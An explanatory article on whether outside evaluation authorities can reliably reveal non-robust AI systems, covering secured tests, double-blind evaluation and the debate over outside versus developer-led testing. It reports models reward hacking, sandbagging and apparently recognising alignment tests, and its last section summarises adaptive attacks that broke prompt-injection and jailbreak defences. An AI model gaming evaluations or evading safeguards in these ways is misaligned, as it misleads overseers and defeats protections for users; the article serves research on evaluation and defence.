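# Whether evaluation authorities can reliably reveal when AI systems are not robust

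## What an evaluation authority is, and what it means for an AI system to lack robustness

An evaluation authority is a trusted organisation that keeps protected tests and runs them on AI systems that other people have built. The term comes from a small group of researchers around Sean McGregor, the founder of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI. They model such a body on the laboratories that certify electrical goods. They want it to find brittleness, where a system does well in familiar conditions but fails after a change that should not have mattered. A robust system keeps behaving acceptably through such changes. Researchers disagree about how far anyone can rely on outside testers to find brittleness, especially where the developers have missed it.

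McGregor, Brennen and Hostetler, in *Is your AI a "Clever Hans"?*, use a horse to explain the problem. Clever Hans became a sensation in 1904 by stamping out the answers to sums. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, would ask for ten minus six, and the horse would stamp four times. Hans got the answers by watching the questioner, who tensed slightly as the stamps added up and relaxed at the right number. Von Osten didn't know he was giving a signal. McGregor and colleagues think the developer of an AI system can easily be in von Osten's position, and that a would-be buyer knows even less. They advise treating any AI product as a Clever Hans until someone proves otherwise.

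In *Clever Hans* (1911), the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes testing the horse by changing what the questioner knew. He showed Hans cards with numbers on them. Hans got 98% right over 42 trials when the questioner knew the number, but 8% right over 49 trials when nobody present had seen the card. For addition, von Osten and Pfungst each whispered one number into the horse's ear, so that no human knew the sum, and Hans got 3 of 31 right. When the two men repeated each sum after telling each other the answer, he got 29 of 31. What the people around him knew would have made no difference to a horse that could add, so the drop in his score showed that Hans could not. A robustness test for an AI system likewise changes something that should make no difference and checks whether performance drops.

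Examining Hans closely had not been enough. A commission of thirteen men did so in September 1904, before these trials, and found no tricks. They had asked only whether anybody was deliberately helping him, but many people took their report to mean that he could think.

### How the design works

*AI Evaluation Authorities* (Chadda, McGregor and colleagues, 2024) defines an evaluation authority as "a programmatic and secured instantiation of one or more tests". A trusted organisation maintains the tests and uses them to set and revise safety standards or scores. "Programmatic" means that software runs the whole test, so the organisation can repeat it on other systems or on later versions of the same one. "Secured" means that the people who built the system never see the test items. By this definition the authority is infrastructure, but the paper also uses the term for the organisation that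 runs it, which is the more natural reading.

The owner of an AI system submits it to the authority as the system under test, either by choosing a model from the public repository Hugging Face or by supplying a packaged copy. The authority holds the protected datasets and the tests. Each test is a program that runs the system on a particular dataset and scores its outputs. Everything runs inside the authority's own infrastructure, where the owner cannot access the data. Software then aggregates the raw results into a report that gives overall findings but not the individual items behind them.

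The secrecy is meant to stop developers from fitting their systems to the test, a problem that testers of physical goods mostly do not have. *Data-Centric Governance* (McGregor and Hostetler, 2023) compares AI with cars. A manufacturer who knows exactly how a crash test works will still find it very hard to cheat, but a developer who has the test data for an AI system can often get a high score just by training on it. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) makes the same point with the example of a student who has glimpsed the exam paper, whose perfect mark then means nothing. Goodhart's law, in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording, is that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". This can happen without any dishonesty, because a team that keeps choosing whichever version scores best will gradually fit its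 system to the test.

Withholding the items has a cost, and Chadda and colleagues accept it openly. A developer might learn that its system does badly on names from a certain language without learning which names. That makes the fault harder to track down. The hope is that the developer will then deal with the underlying weakness, having no list of examples to patch. (Even a secret test loses some of its value as developers see more and more scores from it.)

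The other half of the case for a standing authority is economic. Before designing one, the group audited Meta's language model RoBERTa, which took eight people several months. In a single month in 2023, users downloaded RoBERTa and its close variants about 27 million times. No team can audit at that pace by hand. McGregor and colleagues argue that people must first work out what could go wrong and what counts as adequate. The measurement that follows relies on code and data, and once these exist, testing another system costs almost nothing.

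### The two prototypes

Chadda and colleagues built a working version and tried it on two kinds of model. The main demonstration was on named entity recognition, the task of identifying names in a text, such as those of people, places and products. Many larger products depend on it, though users usually don't see it. The researchers suspect that it was behind several failures on Facebook. In one, automated moderation flagged the name of Plymouth Hoe, an English landmark, as offensive. In another, posts promoting the terrorist group al-Shabaab in Arabic, Somali and Kiswahili went unflagged. The researchers could not confirm their suspicion without access to Facebook's systems.

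Chadda and colleagues tested whether language models recognise personal names equally well across languages. They ran the test on three models from Hugging Face that other developers had already adapted to the task, and produced a dated report comparing the results. The authority did not share the names used in the test. The report made no recommendation, because the right choice depends on which languages a buyer cares about. It also set no pass mark. Chadda and colleagues say that, for most questions of this sort, it is hard to defend any particular threshold for "good enough", so they compared the models with each other instead.

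The second demonstration used images. The researchers took six versions of ResNet, a family of image classifiers that differ in their number of layers, and imagined a buyer looking for the smallest one that could cope with poor pictures. They fed all six increasingly blurred images and plotted how performance fell as the blur grew. The same software could evidently handle a quite different type of model. The demonstration is weaker evidence about protected testing, because the corruptions came from a collection that other researchers had described in 2018.

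Both demonstrations were prototypes, and Chadda and colleagues used that word. The system held one test for language models. In slides from the previous year, *AI Evaluation Authorities*, Chadda, McGregor and colleagues (2023) had called the sample report a proof of concept and compared the eventual service to *Consumer Reports*, the American magazine that tests household products. The demonstrations show that one protected test can score several systems repeatably. Neither compared the authority's findings with what the models' developers already knew, so they don't show whether an authority finds things that developers miss.

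The prototype's software has since become Dyff, a free, open-source platform. Its catalogue entry, OECD's *Dyff*, describes the same arrangement, in which systems run inside the platform and the evaluation data never leaves. In July 2026 the US standards agency, NIST (2026), published a road map for a similar service. NIST acts as a neutral third party, volunteers submit models, other organisations contribute unpublished data, and a public leaderboard lists each model's scores by name, with their uncertainty. The service launched with three tests and results from a single model, and aims to reach hundreds of tests. Government institutes and private firms also test today's leading models, though often without standing tests of this kind.

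One weakness in the 2024 design was that the owner had to hand over the system, which a company is unlikely to do with a model worth billions. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, including McGregor, 2026) reports a way around this. The test ran in a secure enclave, a processor that encrypts everything in its memory so that even the machine's operator cannot read it. Google supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of its lighter proprietary models. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), the non-profit where McGregor works, supplied unpublished prompts from AILuminate, an industry benchmark of requests for harmful content, and judged the answers. Google did not see the prompts, and AVERI did not see the model's weights, the numbers that make it up.

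The guarantee is weaker than the name suggests, because AVERI was still trusting Google to some degree, which is roughly what the method is supposed to make unnecessary. In the full design, each side can check that the other's hidden code has no means of sending data out. That check was incomplete because Google's model relied on proprietary code that the team could not strip out in time, and AVERI went ahead knowing this. Google's own services also helped verify which software the enclave was running. This is a first pilot, and Trask and colleagues list both problems as future work.

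### Robust against what?

A buyer learns very little from hearing that a system is "robust" unless they are also told what it is robust against. The blurred pictures are an example of accidental corruption. The right answer stays the same, since a photograph of a dog blurred by a shaking camera still shows a dog. Testers can produce this damage with little effort and in graded amounts, so it is probably the easiest kind of brittleness to measure.

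A change of setting is harder to imitate, because the tester needs data from the place where people will actually use the system. McGregor and Hostetler's example is the Deepfake Detection Challenge, which Facebook launched in 2019 to find software that could recognise manipulated video. The competitors made good progress on footage that Facebook had filmed and altered itself. But Facebook awarded the million-dollar prize according to how the detectors did on withheld videos from real users. These are the figures for two of the entrants:

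| | Accuracy on Facebook's footage | Rank | Accuracy on users' videos | Rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Competitor 1 | about 83% | 1 | about 57% | 905 |
| Competitor 2 | about 82% | 4 | about 65% | 1 |

The users' videos were just different, and nobody had made them to fool a detector. The detectors had mostly learned to detect swapped faces and missed many other manipulations. Later analysis found that they also raised false alarms over people with skin conditions such as vitiligo. The change in the ranking is arguably worse than the drop in accuracy, because a buyer who relied on the first scores would have picked a detector that 904 others beat in real use.

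Attackers also look for inputs on which a system fails. In the audit behind the name-recognition test, *Saisiyat is where it is at! Auditing multi-lingual AI models*, Calix and Ben-Joseph replaced the characters' names in 13 classic novels with names from various languages and measured how many a multilingual version of RoBERTa could still find. When they deliberately altered the spelling of the names, the model found significantly fewer in most languages. Someone could exploit this to get a name past an automated filter.

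Good results on one kind of robustness are weak evidence of the others. A classifier that copes with heavy blur may still fail against an attacker, whose changes can be far smaller than blur and are deliberately chosen. Unlike a camera that blurs an image, an attacker can also study a defence and try something else. A fixed set of test items can therefore sample accidental changes fairly well, but it can include only the attacks that somebody had thought of when it was written.

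### How an authority differs from other testing

People in the field use these terms loosely. Experts at a 2024 workshop held by Stanford, MIT and Princeton asked for better terminology for third-party evaluation, according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024). An authority's protected test is most similar to a benchmark, which is a fixed and usually public set of items with a scoring rule. Chadda and colleagues distinguish the two by purpose, since developers use a benchmark to improve their systems and an authority uses its tests to assess them. But the same researchers also hope that companies will compete on an authority's safety scores, as they once competed on famous image benchmarks, which would make those scores a target for developers too. The main difference would then be how well the authority guards its data.

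A one-off audit can go deeper than a standing test because the auditors study a single system, decide what might go wrong with it, and can follow up on anything odd. Their findings start to go out of date as soon as the developer changes the system. An evaluation authority turns part of that work into tests it can repeat, but these only check for things that somebody has already written code to check.

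In-house testers know the system best and can test it every day. McGregor and Hostetler say that companies can and should build such tests themselves, but worry that a company in a hurry to capture a market will press its testers to approve the product early, and that a team that both builds and verifies a system tends to adjust the requirements to whatever the system can already do. Von Osten's case suggests that the people closest to a system may also, without meaning to, be part of the reason it appears to work. An outside organisation escapes the pressure to approve a product early only if its income does not depend on the company's goodwill.

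Red-teaming means having people play the attacker. A red team improvises, dropping what fails and building on what works, so it can find failures that nobody had listed. Its work is difficult to repeat exactly because a second team will try different things, which makes it hard to compare two systems or tell whether a new version is better. The 2023 slides called the authority's output a "red team report", which blurs the distinction between red-teaming and running protected tests. An organisation could do both by adding each new failure its red team finds to the protected tests.

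### What "reliably" asks for

McGregor and Hostetler conclude from the deepfake contest that "evaluation authorities have the ability to detect when systems are not robust". This seems right as a claim about ability, and a single clear case is enough to support it. The claim that they can do so reliably is stronger and has two separate requirements.

One requirement for reliability is that the evaluator usually finds a failure when one exists. The probability that it does is called the detection rate, and each kind of failure has its own. An evaluator might catch nearly every problem with blurred images but hardly any deliberate attacks. Estimating the rate would require giving the evaluator systems with known faults and counting how many it finds, because reports of successful detections leave out the failures that nobody noticed.

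The other requirement is that the failures an evaluator reports are real. To make sure of this, Pfungst ran many trials and alternated those in which the questioner knew the answer with those in which nobody did, so that von Osten could not blame the bad results on a tired horse. A high detection rate does not guarantee that reported failures are real. If 20 systems out of 100 have a certain fault, and a test catches 16 of them but also wrongly flags 8 of the 80 sound ones, the detection rate is 80%, but a third of the 24 flagged systems do not have the fault.

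The two demands conflict, as Calix and Ben-Joseph's audit shows. They thought other researchers were too quick to call a model biased over differences within its margin of error, so they borrowed the four-fifths rule, which American courts use in discrimination cases. For each language, they divided the share of names the model found by the share of English names it found, and called the model biased only if the ratio was at least 20% away from equality. By that rule, they found no bias in any of the widely spoken languages they tried. They could have stopped there and cleared the model, but they went on to test rarer languages. With names from Saisiyat, which is spoken by a small community in Taiwan and was missing from the model's training data, the ratio fell far enough to count as bias.

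The strict rule makes that finding more believable. It also means that if a model found, for example, 15% fewer Korean names than English ones, the audit would not have reported the gap. The auditors found the failure only because they thought of adding another language, and no threshold would have revealed it without that addition.

What the evaluator thinks to include in a test probably matters most. Amazon's test for devices that listen for the word "Alexa" became the industry standard, and testers run it in laboratories with carefully calibrated equipment. McGregor and Hostetler report that most of the speakers in its data had a standard Nebraska accent. Devices passed, went on sale, and worked less well for Black users. The test's detection rate for that failure was close to zero, and keeping the recordings secret would not have raised it. NIST warns in its *FAQs* against expecting a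 model's scores on the current handful of tasks in its programme to carry over to new data. Even with many more tasks, it says, only some generalisation might be possible, in some circumstances.

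## Three answers: outside discovery, developer-led testing, and doubt that testing can settle the matter

The debate is about how far to rely on outside testing. Some researchers expect outsiders to find problems that developers miss. The leading AI companies mostly present outsiders as a check on testing that the companies lead. Sceptics doubt that any tests can show whether a system is safe to release. Still, nobody in the debate wants developers to stop testing their own systems, and almost nobody wants outsiders to stop.

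### Outsiders reveal what developers miss

The case for outside discovery goes roughly like this:

1. Developers' tests share the developers' assumptions, and they become targets that the developers optimise for.
2. Outsiders bring other methods, other expertise and other incentives.
3. Once an outsider has found a failure and recorded how to reproduce it, anyone can check it.
4. Therefore outsiders can reveal failures that developers miss.

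Chadda and colleagues concede that having a system's developers write its tests is cheaper, but they call developers "most biased toward the capabilities of a system" and think outside auditors may be better placed to find its limits. They also cite the standard AI textbook, in which Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig tell students to lock the test data away until training is finished, and to get completely new data if they dislike the result and want to try again. In Chadda and colleagues' experience of evaluating commercial products, people often forget this rule once they leave the classroom.

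Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, give two reasons why a company's own tests fall short. First, nobody can fully anticipate the risks of a system they are building, and a close-knit team is prone to groupthink, in which people keep their doubts to themselves and explain warnings away. Second, the rush to market that worries McGregor and Hostetler can also lead a company to narrow the scope of its tests.

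These faults need different remedies. A company could improve the incentives, at least partly, by protecting its safety team from the people who set launch dates. That wouldn't help with a risk that nobody at the company has thought of. An outsider with the same training and testing habits might not think of it either, even if the company doesn't pay them.

So a lot depends on how much the outsiders differ from a company's own testers. In *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*, a talk to other AI safety researchers, Longpre (2025) calls the companies' testing teams "phenomenal" but says their coverage is too narrow. By his estimate, about a billion people use general-purpose AI systems, in tens of languages, and a company's testers probably don't include a fluent speaker of each. People worry about these systems as companions for children, as hacking tools and in many other roles, and each role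 requires different expertise to test. Doctors, lawyers, journalists and ordinary users can all report what they see. The Saisiyat names that exposed RoBERTa's weakness are a small example of a test a developer would be unlikely to think of.

Brundage and colleagues point out that outside auditors who work with several companies can also compare systems, notice a weakness that several of them share, and carry a good fix from one company to another. A company that tests only its own models has much less to compare them with.

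### Reporting a flaw so that others can check it

Finding a failure does little good unless the report reaches people who can fix it. According to Longpre, people who come across a flaw in an AI system tend to keep quiet because they don't know where to report it, email a single company, or post it on social media before someone else does. Emailing one company is often not enough, because many jailbreaks, which are inputs phrased or constructed to bypass a model's safeguards, work on several companies' models. A public post reaches everyone, including people who want to use the jailbreak.

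*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the talk, proposes borrowing the arrangements that software companies already use for security flaws. Researchers who look for flaws would follow rules of engagement and use a standard report form, with enough detail for the recipient to reproduce the flaw and judge its urgency. AI companies would run disclosure programmes that cover many kinds of flaw and include a safe harbour, meaning legal protection for researchers who probe a system in good faith. Shared infrastructure would pass each report to everyone the flaw affects. If someone has planted bad examples in a training dataset, for instance, those affected might include the data's supplier and the companies that build products on the model.

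Companies already pay for this kind of help in software security. Longpre says Google paid outside researchers $12 million in one year for finding flaws in its software. When he spoke in April 2025, AI developers had only begun to offer similar rewards for flaws in their models' behaviour, and researchers who looked for such flaws lacked the legal protection that software security researchers had.

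A reproducible report also removes much of the developer's need to trust whoever found the flaw, because the developer can enter the same input and see what happens. This is hard to reconcile with an evaluation authority, whose design depends on withholding the inputs. The authority can rerun its hidden test and get the same score, which shows that the test is repeatable, but the developer still has to trust that the items were fair. Public flaw reports and protected tests are both forms of outside discovery, but a public report lets everyone check one failure, while a protected test can still be used to measure later systems.

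The three papers that support outside discovery are not fully independent of each other, since McGregor co-wrote all three. Still, two of them have dozens of authors between them, from universities, companies and non-profits.

### The step from "can" to "reliably"

The four-step argument above seems sound, but it shows only that outsiders can reveal failures, not how often they will. Showing how often would require a further premise about a slightly unusual kind of detection rate.

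Suppose a system has 100 faults. The developer finds 70, and an outside evaluator, working separately, finds 50. The evaluator's 50% detection rate doesn't show how many of those faults the developer missed. If both tend to find the easy faults, all 50 could be among the developer's 70, so the evaluator would have found nothing new. If the evaluator searched where the developer had not, it could have found all 30 that the developer missed. If the two searches were statistically independent, it would have found about 15 of those 30.

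The premise must therefore concern faults that survive the developer's own testing. Outsiders' different methods and expertise are a reason to expect them to find such faults fairly well, but they don't establish how often outsiders would succeed. Brundage and colleagues claim only that outside assessment "can surface" problems that developers then fix. They report that, as of December 2025, most evaluators had the same access as any member of the public and usually tested a system once, although companies went on changing it. They grade audits by how much confidence each justifies, and say that the two highest grades are not yet feasible. They present reliable outside auditing as something the field could build with several years' work.

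### Developers should lead, and outsiders should confirm

The argument for developer-led testing starts from knowledge. The people who built a model know which safeguards it has, how its earlier versions failed and what changed last week. They can test it all through training, and they can repair what they find. Outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its public release, according to Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a group that studies the capabilities of AI systems. Kasten was speaking in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, a report from September 2026. (The companies set these deadlines, so the outsiders' disadvantage is partly the companies' own doing.)

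In a report on third-party assessment, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, describes how its members divide up the work. It says outside assessments can complement a developer's internal processes but do not replace them. Outsiders can serve three functions, which the Forum calls confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

Confirmation, in which an outsider checks the developer's own tests, fits developer-led testing most closely. The outsider might rerun some of the tests, perhaps only those on which the model scored slightly below a danger threshold. They might ask whether a hacking exercise measures the ability to attack real systems or only skill at puzzles. Or they might read the whole argument from the test results to the release decision, looking for mistakes such as treating a failure to find evidence of danger as evidence that there is none.

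The Forum says that rerunning tests often reveals subtle but important problems, including models that are surprisingly sensitive to small changes in the wording of a prompt. Such sensitivity is a clear example of brittleness. But a reviewer who works from the developer's list of tests is unlikely to find a type of failure that the list doesn't cover.

The Forum describes "robustness" as a function that outsiders serve, meaning the robustness of the evidence about a model. Outsiders apply their own methods or try to defeat the safeguards as an attacker would. The Forum's examples of groups with their own methods are METR, a non-profit that measures how well AI systems work on their own, and Apollo Research, which looks for scheming, where a model covertly pursues aims that its users did not give it. The Forum comes close to the case for outside discovery when it says that independent methods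 can reveal risks "invisible to internal evaluation frameworks". But it also says that outsiders' methods vary in quality, that few people combine skill in testing AI with deep knowledge of a field such as biosecurity, and that even expert teams might miss a new kind of attack. It adds that the most dangerous attacks might come to light only after release, when many different people start probing the system.

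Supplementation means outsiders lend the developer skills or staff. For example, a biosecurity specialist might design a test that the company then uses internally. This probably improves the developer's testing, but the specialist is helping to produce the developer's evidence rather than checking it.

The Forum and the supporters of outside discovery differ mainly over who is in charge. In the Forum's account, developers bring in outsiders at the times and depths "most likely to produce meaningful test signals", and developers decide what those are. A recent example from OpenAI shows why critics dislike this. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he would give outside researchers "employee level" access to evaluate safety, but the pilot programme that followed appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*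 (2026).

### How an outsider can get the wrong answer

The best argument for involving developers closely is that testing a modern model is easy to get wrong. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) explains how. Evaluators used to ask a model a question and grade the answer. Today's models can work through a task over many steps inside a "harness", software that gives them tools, tracks their progress and lets them retry after a mistake. A model that finishes a task in one harness may never finish it in another.

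A model's test results also depend on how many tokens (the small units of text it reads and writes) it is allowed to use. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates leading models, had models attack simulated computer networks. Raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the highest budget, so the test did not establish the most the models could do.

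Barnett and Thiergart (2024) describe an older, starker case in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. When testers first ran the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the software vulnerabilities of one common type. Other researchers, in a project named Naptime, then put the same model in a better harness, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. Anyone who had relied on the first result would have thought the model nearly harmless in this respect.

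OpenAI lists five hazards that can distort a result:

| Hazard | What happens | Usual effect on the score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward hacking | The model gets credit through a shortcut in the task or the scoring | Too high |
| Contamination | The model met the answers in training, or finds them during the test | Too high |
| Refusals | The model declines a task that it may be able to do | Too low |
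| Broken problems | The task is impossible, or the answer key is wrong | Too low |
| Sandbagging | The model deliberately does badly | Too low |

If the test is meant to measure robustness, an outsider who doesn't check for these hazards could miss real failures when scores are inflated and report false ones when scores are deflated. The outsider could therefore fall short on both requirements for reliability.

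Reward hacking roughly doubled METR's first estimate of GPT-5.4's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long a person would need, that a model can complete at a given success rate. METR first estimated roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes were reward hacking, and when METR discounted them, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

OpenAI uses such cases to argue for better evaluation reports, not against outsiders, whose work it calls critical. Its examples somewhat weaken the idea that developers need to lead. METR, an outside evaluator, published the corrected figure itself. The playbook also describes how expert attackers at the AI Security Institute built their own harness to test GPT-5.5's safeguards against misuse for hacking. They found a universal jailbreak, a single technique that got the model to produce forbidden content across the whole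 set of malicious requests OpenAI had supplied. These outsiders understood the importance of the set-up. The cases show that an evaluator needs to be competent, but not that it needs to work under the developer's direction.

Developers' own tests can be bad too. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), which draws on the company's experience, warns that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it" and that good evals are hard to build.

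Proponents of developer-led testing do seem right that outsiders do better with the developer's help, and good evaluators ask for it. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* includes a request for regular technical discussions with the company's own testers about the safeguards, the best ways to draw out the model's abilities, and internal test results. OpenAI says it now gives evaluators such guidance. It also asks those who test capabilities to run at least a baseline in Codex, its own coding tool, so that they don't rely only on a stripped-down interface.

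A developer's help can also narrow an evaluator's search. The universal jailbreak worked on requests that OpenAI had chosen, so it is weaker evidence about requests that OpenAI had not thought of. An evaluator who borrows the developer's tools, its list of dangerous requests and its view of what counts as an attack will probably make fewer mistakes, but may also overlook some of the same things the developer does. A list of weaknesses that the developer already knows about seems safer to accept, since it shows outsiders where they don't need to look. The Forum recommends sharing such lists for that reason.

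### Testing cannot carry this weight

Sceptics think both camps are arguing over who should run tests that are not good enough. Their simplest reason is that there is too much to test. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, points out that the number of test items needed for a given level of coverage grows exponentially with the number of ways a task can vary. If a tester wants to try every combination of ten settings per feature, a task with three features takes 1,000 items and a task with ten features takes 10 billion. General-purpose systems are even harder to cover because users can combine tasks however they like, as in Burden's example of solving an equation through poetry in Latin.

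This argument is weaker than it looks for accidental failures. An evaluator with a random sample of real uses could estimate how often a system fails from a few thousand cases, however many features those cases had, just as a pollster can estimate public opinion without interviewing every possible kind of voter. But nobody can sample uses that people have not yet invented, and an attacker may need only one bad input and can keep looking for it long after the evaluator has stopped.

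Burden criticizes current testing methods but doesn't conclude that testing is hopeless. He wants testers to infer what a system can do from how its performance changes as tasks get harder. For a system that solves mazes, he would rather know the largest maze it can reliably solve than its average score on a particular set, because the size is a better guide to how it will do on mazes nobody has tried. He considers robust evaluation necessary for safety, though not sufficient.

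A related doubt is whether test results carry over to other settings. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people might lose control of AI systems, told NPR that it is very hard to make sure results are informative beyond the specific settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said that researchers haven't worked out how to evaluate even the simplest kind of AI effectively. Moving from a single model to a full system, and then to several interacting systems, adds more sources of variation.

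The system may also notice that it is being tested. Apollo Research gave GPT-5.5 a situation in which high scores might lead its developers to block its release or remove some of its knowledge. The model still answered correctly, but according to OpenAI, its written reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected an alignment test in 52% of those samples and in none of the comparison samples. Its good behaviour is harder to interpret if it had guessed what the testers were looking for. A photograph classifier cannot recognise a test, so this concern applies to the most capable systems and hardly at all to the simple ones that Chadda and colleagues tested.

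Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, argue that these doubts reflect a general limit of testing. Completing a dangerous task proves that a model can do it, but a model that fails may only have lacked the right harness or prompt, as GPT-4 Turbo did. Tests can therefore establish a minimum for a model's capabilities but not a maximum. Their argument is about dangerous capabilities, but it also applies to robustness, since one successful attack proves that a safeguard can fail, while no number of unsuccessful attacks fully rules that out.

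Barnett and Thiergart allow one exception in principle, for human misuse. Testing could be enough there if evaluators were better than any attacker at finding ways to exploit the model. Evaluators might gain that advantage by working with versions that have had no safety training, which attackers can't get unless someone steals or publishes them. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators can probably outdo amateurs but perhaps not a hostile state, and that the evaluations of 2024 were extremely likely to overlook important threats. They allow no exception for an AI system that acts on its own against people's wishes, because it might use abilities that no human tester managed to draw out.

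These doubts challenge the inference from "we found nothing" to "it is safe", but they don't count against a failure that somebody has found. The official testers reject that inference too. The UK's AI Safety Institute (2024; now the AI Security Institute) wrote that its evaluations were "not comprehensive assessments of an AI system's safety" and that it did not aim to designate any system as safe. It described itself as a secondary check and took no responsibility for companies' decisions to release their models. In its later account of early lessons, the institute said the science was too young for independent evaluations to serve as certificates.

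Sceptics can fairly quote these disclaimers, but the institute drew a different conclusion from them and kept testing. It thinks independent evaluations can give a fuller picture of a system's risks and safeguards than developers may get by themselves. Conrad Stosz, who chairs an industry group of evaluators, told NPR that there was no single answer to whether today's evaluations are sufficient, but that their results are among the best evidence the industry has. Mallen, also interviewed by NPR, thought there was now fairly strong evidence that current AI systems that cheat on tasks are not doing so in pursuit of a long-term goal. This is a substantial conclusion to draw from tests that, according to sceptics, show little beyond their own settings.

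### Who should have to prove what

Some people who campaign to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, have an objection to evaluation regimes that would apply even if the tests were good. Leading experts have warned that AI could cause human extinction, but they disagree about how likely this is and how to avoid it. The campaigners say that when experts reasonably disagree about whether a research programme might kill everyone, the company running it should have to show that it won't. Evaluation before release instead lets the company carry on until an outsider demonstrates that a particular system is dangerous, so if the outsider finds nothing or runs out of time, the company goes ahead.

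The campaigners add that finding danger achieves little unless a law forces the company to act, and that evaluation absorbs people and money that could have gone into getting such a law passed. In *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, Alfour (2026), who devised a campaign plan for the group ControlAI, makes a similar complaint about AI policy organisations in general. He says most politicians and members of the public have never heard of the extinction risk, while the organisations that could tell them are preoccupied with seeming respectable.

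The point about the law was largely right in the autumn of 2026. NPR reported in September that no law required outside evaluation of AI models, and that the European Union's AI Act only recommended it to large developers. Six American companies had just made a voluntary promise to the White House to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. This may change. California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits, according to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). But a requirement to be audited would not by itself oblige a company to act on the findings.

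It is harder to say whether evaluation gets in the way of stricter rules. Its defenders reply that lawmakers find it easier to demand testing when competent testers already exist. The history of medicine is encouraging for both sides. As Brundage and colleagues recount, drugs needed approval before sale only after a medicine called sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people in 1937, and the thalidomide disaster later led governments to demand proof that drugs worked. The burden of proof moved to manufacturers, as campaigners want it to in AI. Testing was no less important afterwards, because manufacturers needed trials to meet that burden and regulators needed people who could judge those trials.

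AI may differ from medicine because, if Barnett and Thiergart are right, no test can currently show that a very capable system is safe. No company could then meet the burden, and the rule would amount to a ban, which many of the campaigners would welcome and some are asking for. Their objection combines a factual claim about what tests can show with a judgement about what society should do when it doesn't know. Better evaluators could resolve the factual claim, but society would still have to decide how much risk is acceptable and who should bear it while the uncertainty lasts.

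The rest of the disagreement comes down to questions that evidence could at least narrow:

- How often do outside testers find failures that the developer had missed, as opposed to failures it already knew about?
- How often do outsiders get a wrong result because of a poor set-up, and do developers do any better?
- Do hidden tests keep finding faults after developers have seen many rounds of scores?
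- How well does performance under test predict what a system will do in real use, especially when attackers choose the inputs?
- When a competent evaluator searches and finds nothing, how much less likely does a serious failure become?

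## Whether outside testers find failures that developers missed

The most useful evidence comes from systems tested first by their developers and later by someone else. Such pairs of results are fairly rare because companies seldom publish claims precise enough to check. The largest collection covers defences for language models, and the two sets of results differ greatly.

### Twelve defences, tested again

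Researchers usually test defences of this kind either with static attacks, which the tester fixes in advance and applies unchanged to every system, or with fairly weak automated attacks that weren't designed for the particular defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) used adaptive attacks, which the attacker keeps adjusting to the particular defence. It tested 12 recent defences, two against jailbreaks and ten against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI system will read, such as an email, so that the system obeys them instead of its user.

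The developers of most of the 12 defenses had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues achieved rates above 90% against most of the 12.

The new attacks usually succeeded, even though the defences worked in quite different ways. Attacks on MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, had a reported success rate of 2% on a standard benchmark, and the new attacks raised it to 96%. Circuit Breakers, a training method against jailbreaks, failed every time. Model Armor, a commercial filter from Google, let through 90% of attacks when it guarded Google's own Gemini 2.5 Pro. The most resistant defence was another filter, PIGuard, which let through 71%.

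Most of the attacks on prompt-injection defences came from an automated search, which used the system's responses to improve its next attempt and could try up to 800 times per task. The researchers also ran an online contest with $20,000 in prizes. More than 500 people took part, without knowing whether they faced a defence or which one, and together they beat all 40 challenges.

People and the automated search attacked the same 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded in each scenario, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. This comparison favors the people, because up to several hundred of them tried each scenario and the search had a single run. Only three contestants attempted all 29. The best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. The detection rate of outside testing evidently depends a lot on the tester.

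The failures seem to be real. Automated attackers are prone to reward hacking, which happened during the work on one of the 12, so the researchers checked the successful attacks by hand.

The choice of defences is a bigger problem. Nasr and colleagues left out designs in which the AI system settles its plan before it reads any untrusted material, because their attack was bound to fail in most of the chosen tasks. They say these designs suit only a limited range of tasks, which is a fair reason to be cautious about them. Five of the researchers had also helped create one of these designs. Still, with such designs excluded, breaking all 12 of the defences tested doesn't show how often outsiders would break a defence picked at random.

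### How Spotlighting scored both 1% and 99%

One of the 12, Spotlighting, uses special markers to separate trusted text from untrusted text, and tells the model which to attend to. Nasr and colleagues tested it on 80 tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI assistant handles simulated messages, calendars and travel bookings. They tried four models with and without the defence. These are the shares of tasks in which the attack succeeded:

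| Model | Static attack, no defence | Static attack, Spotlighting | Adaptive attack, no defence | Adaptive attack, Spotlighting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 28% | 100% | 99% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% | 28% | 100% | 99% |
| MetaSecAlign 70B | 5% | 1% | 96% | 99% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 0% | 75% | 47% |

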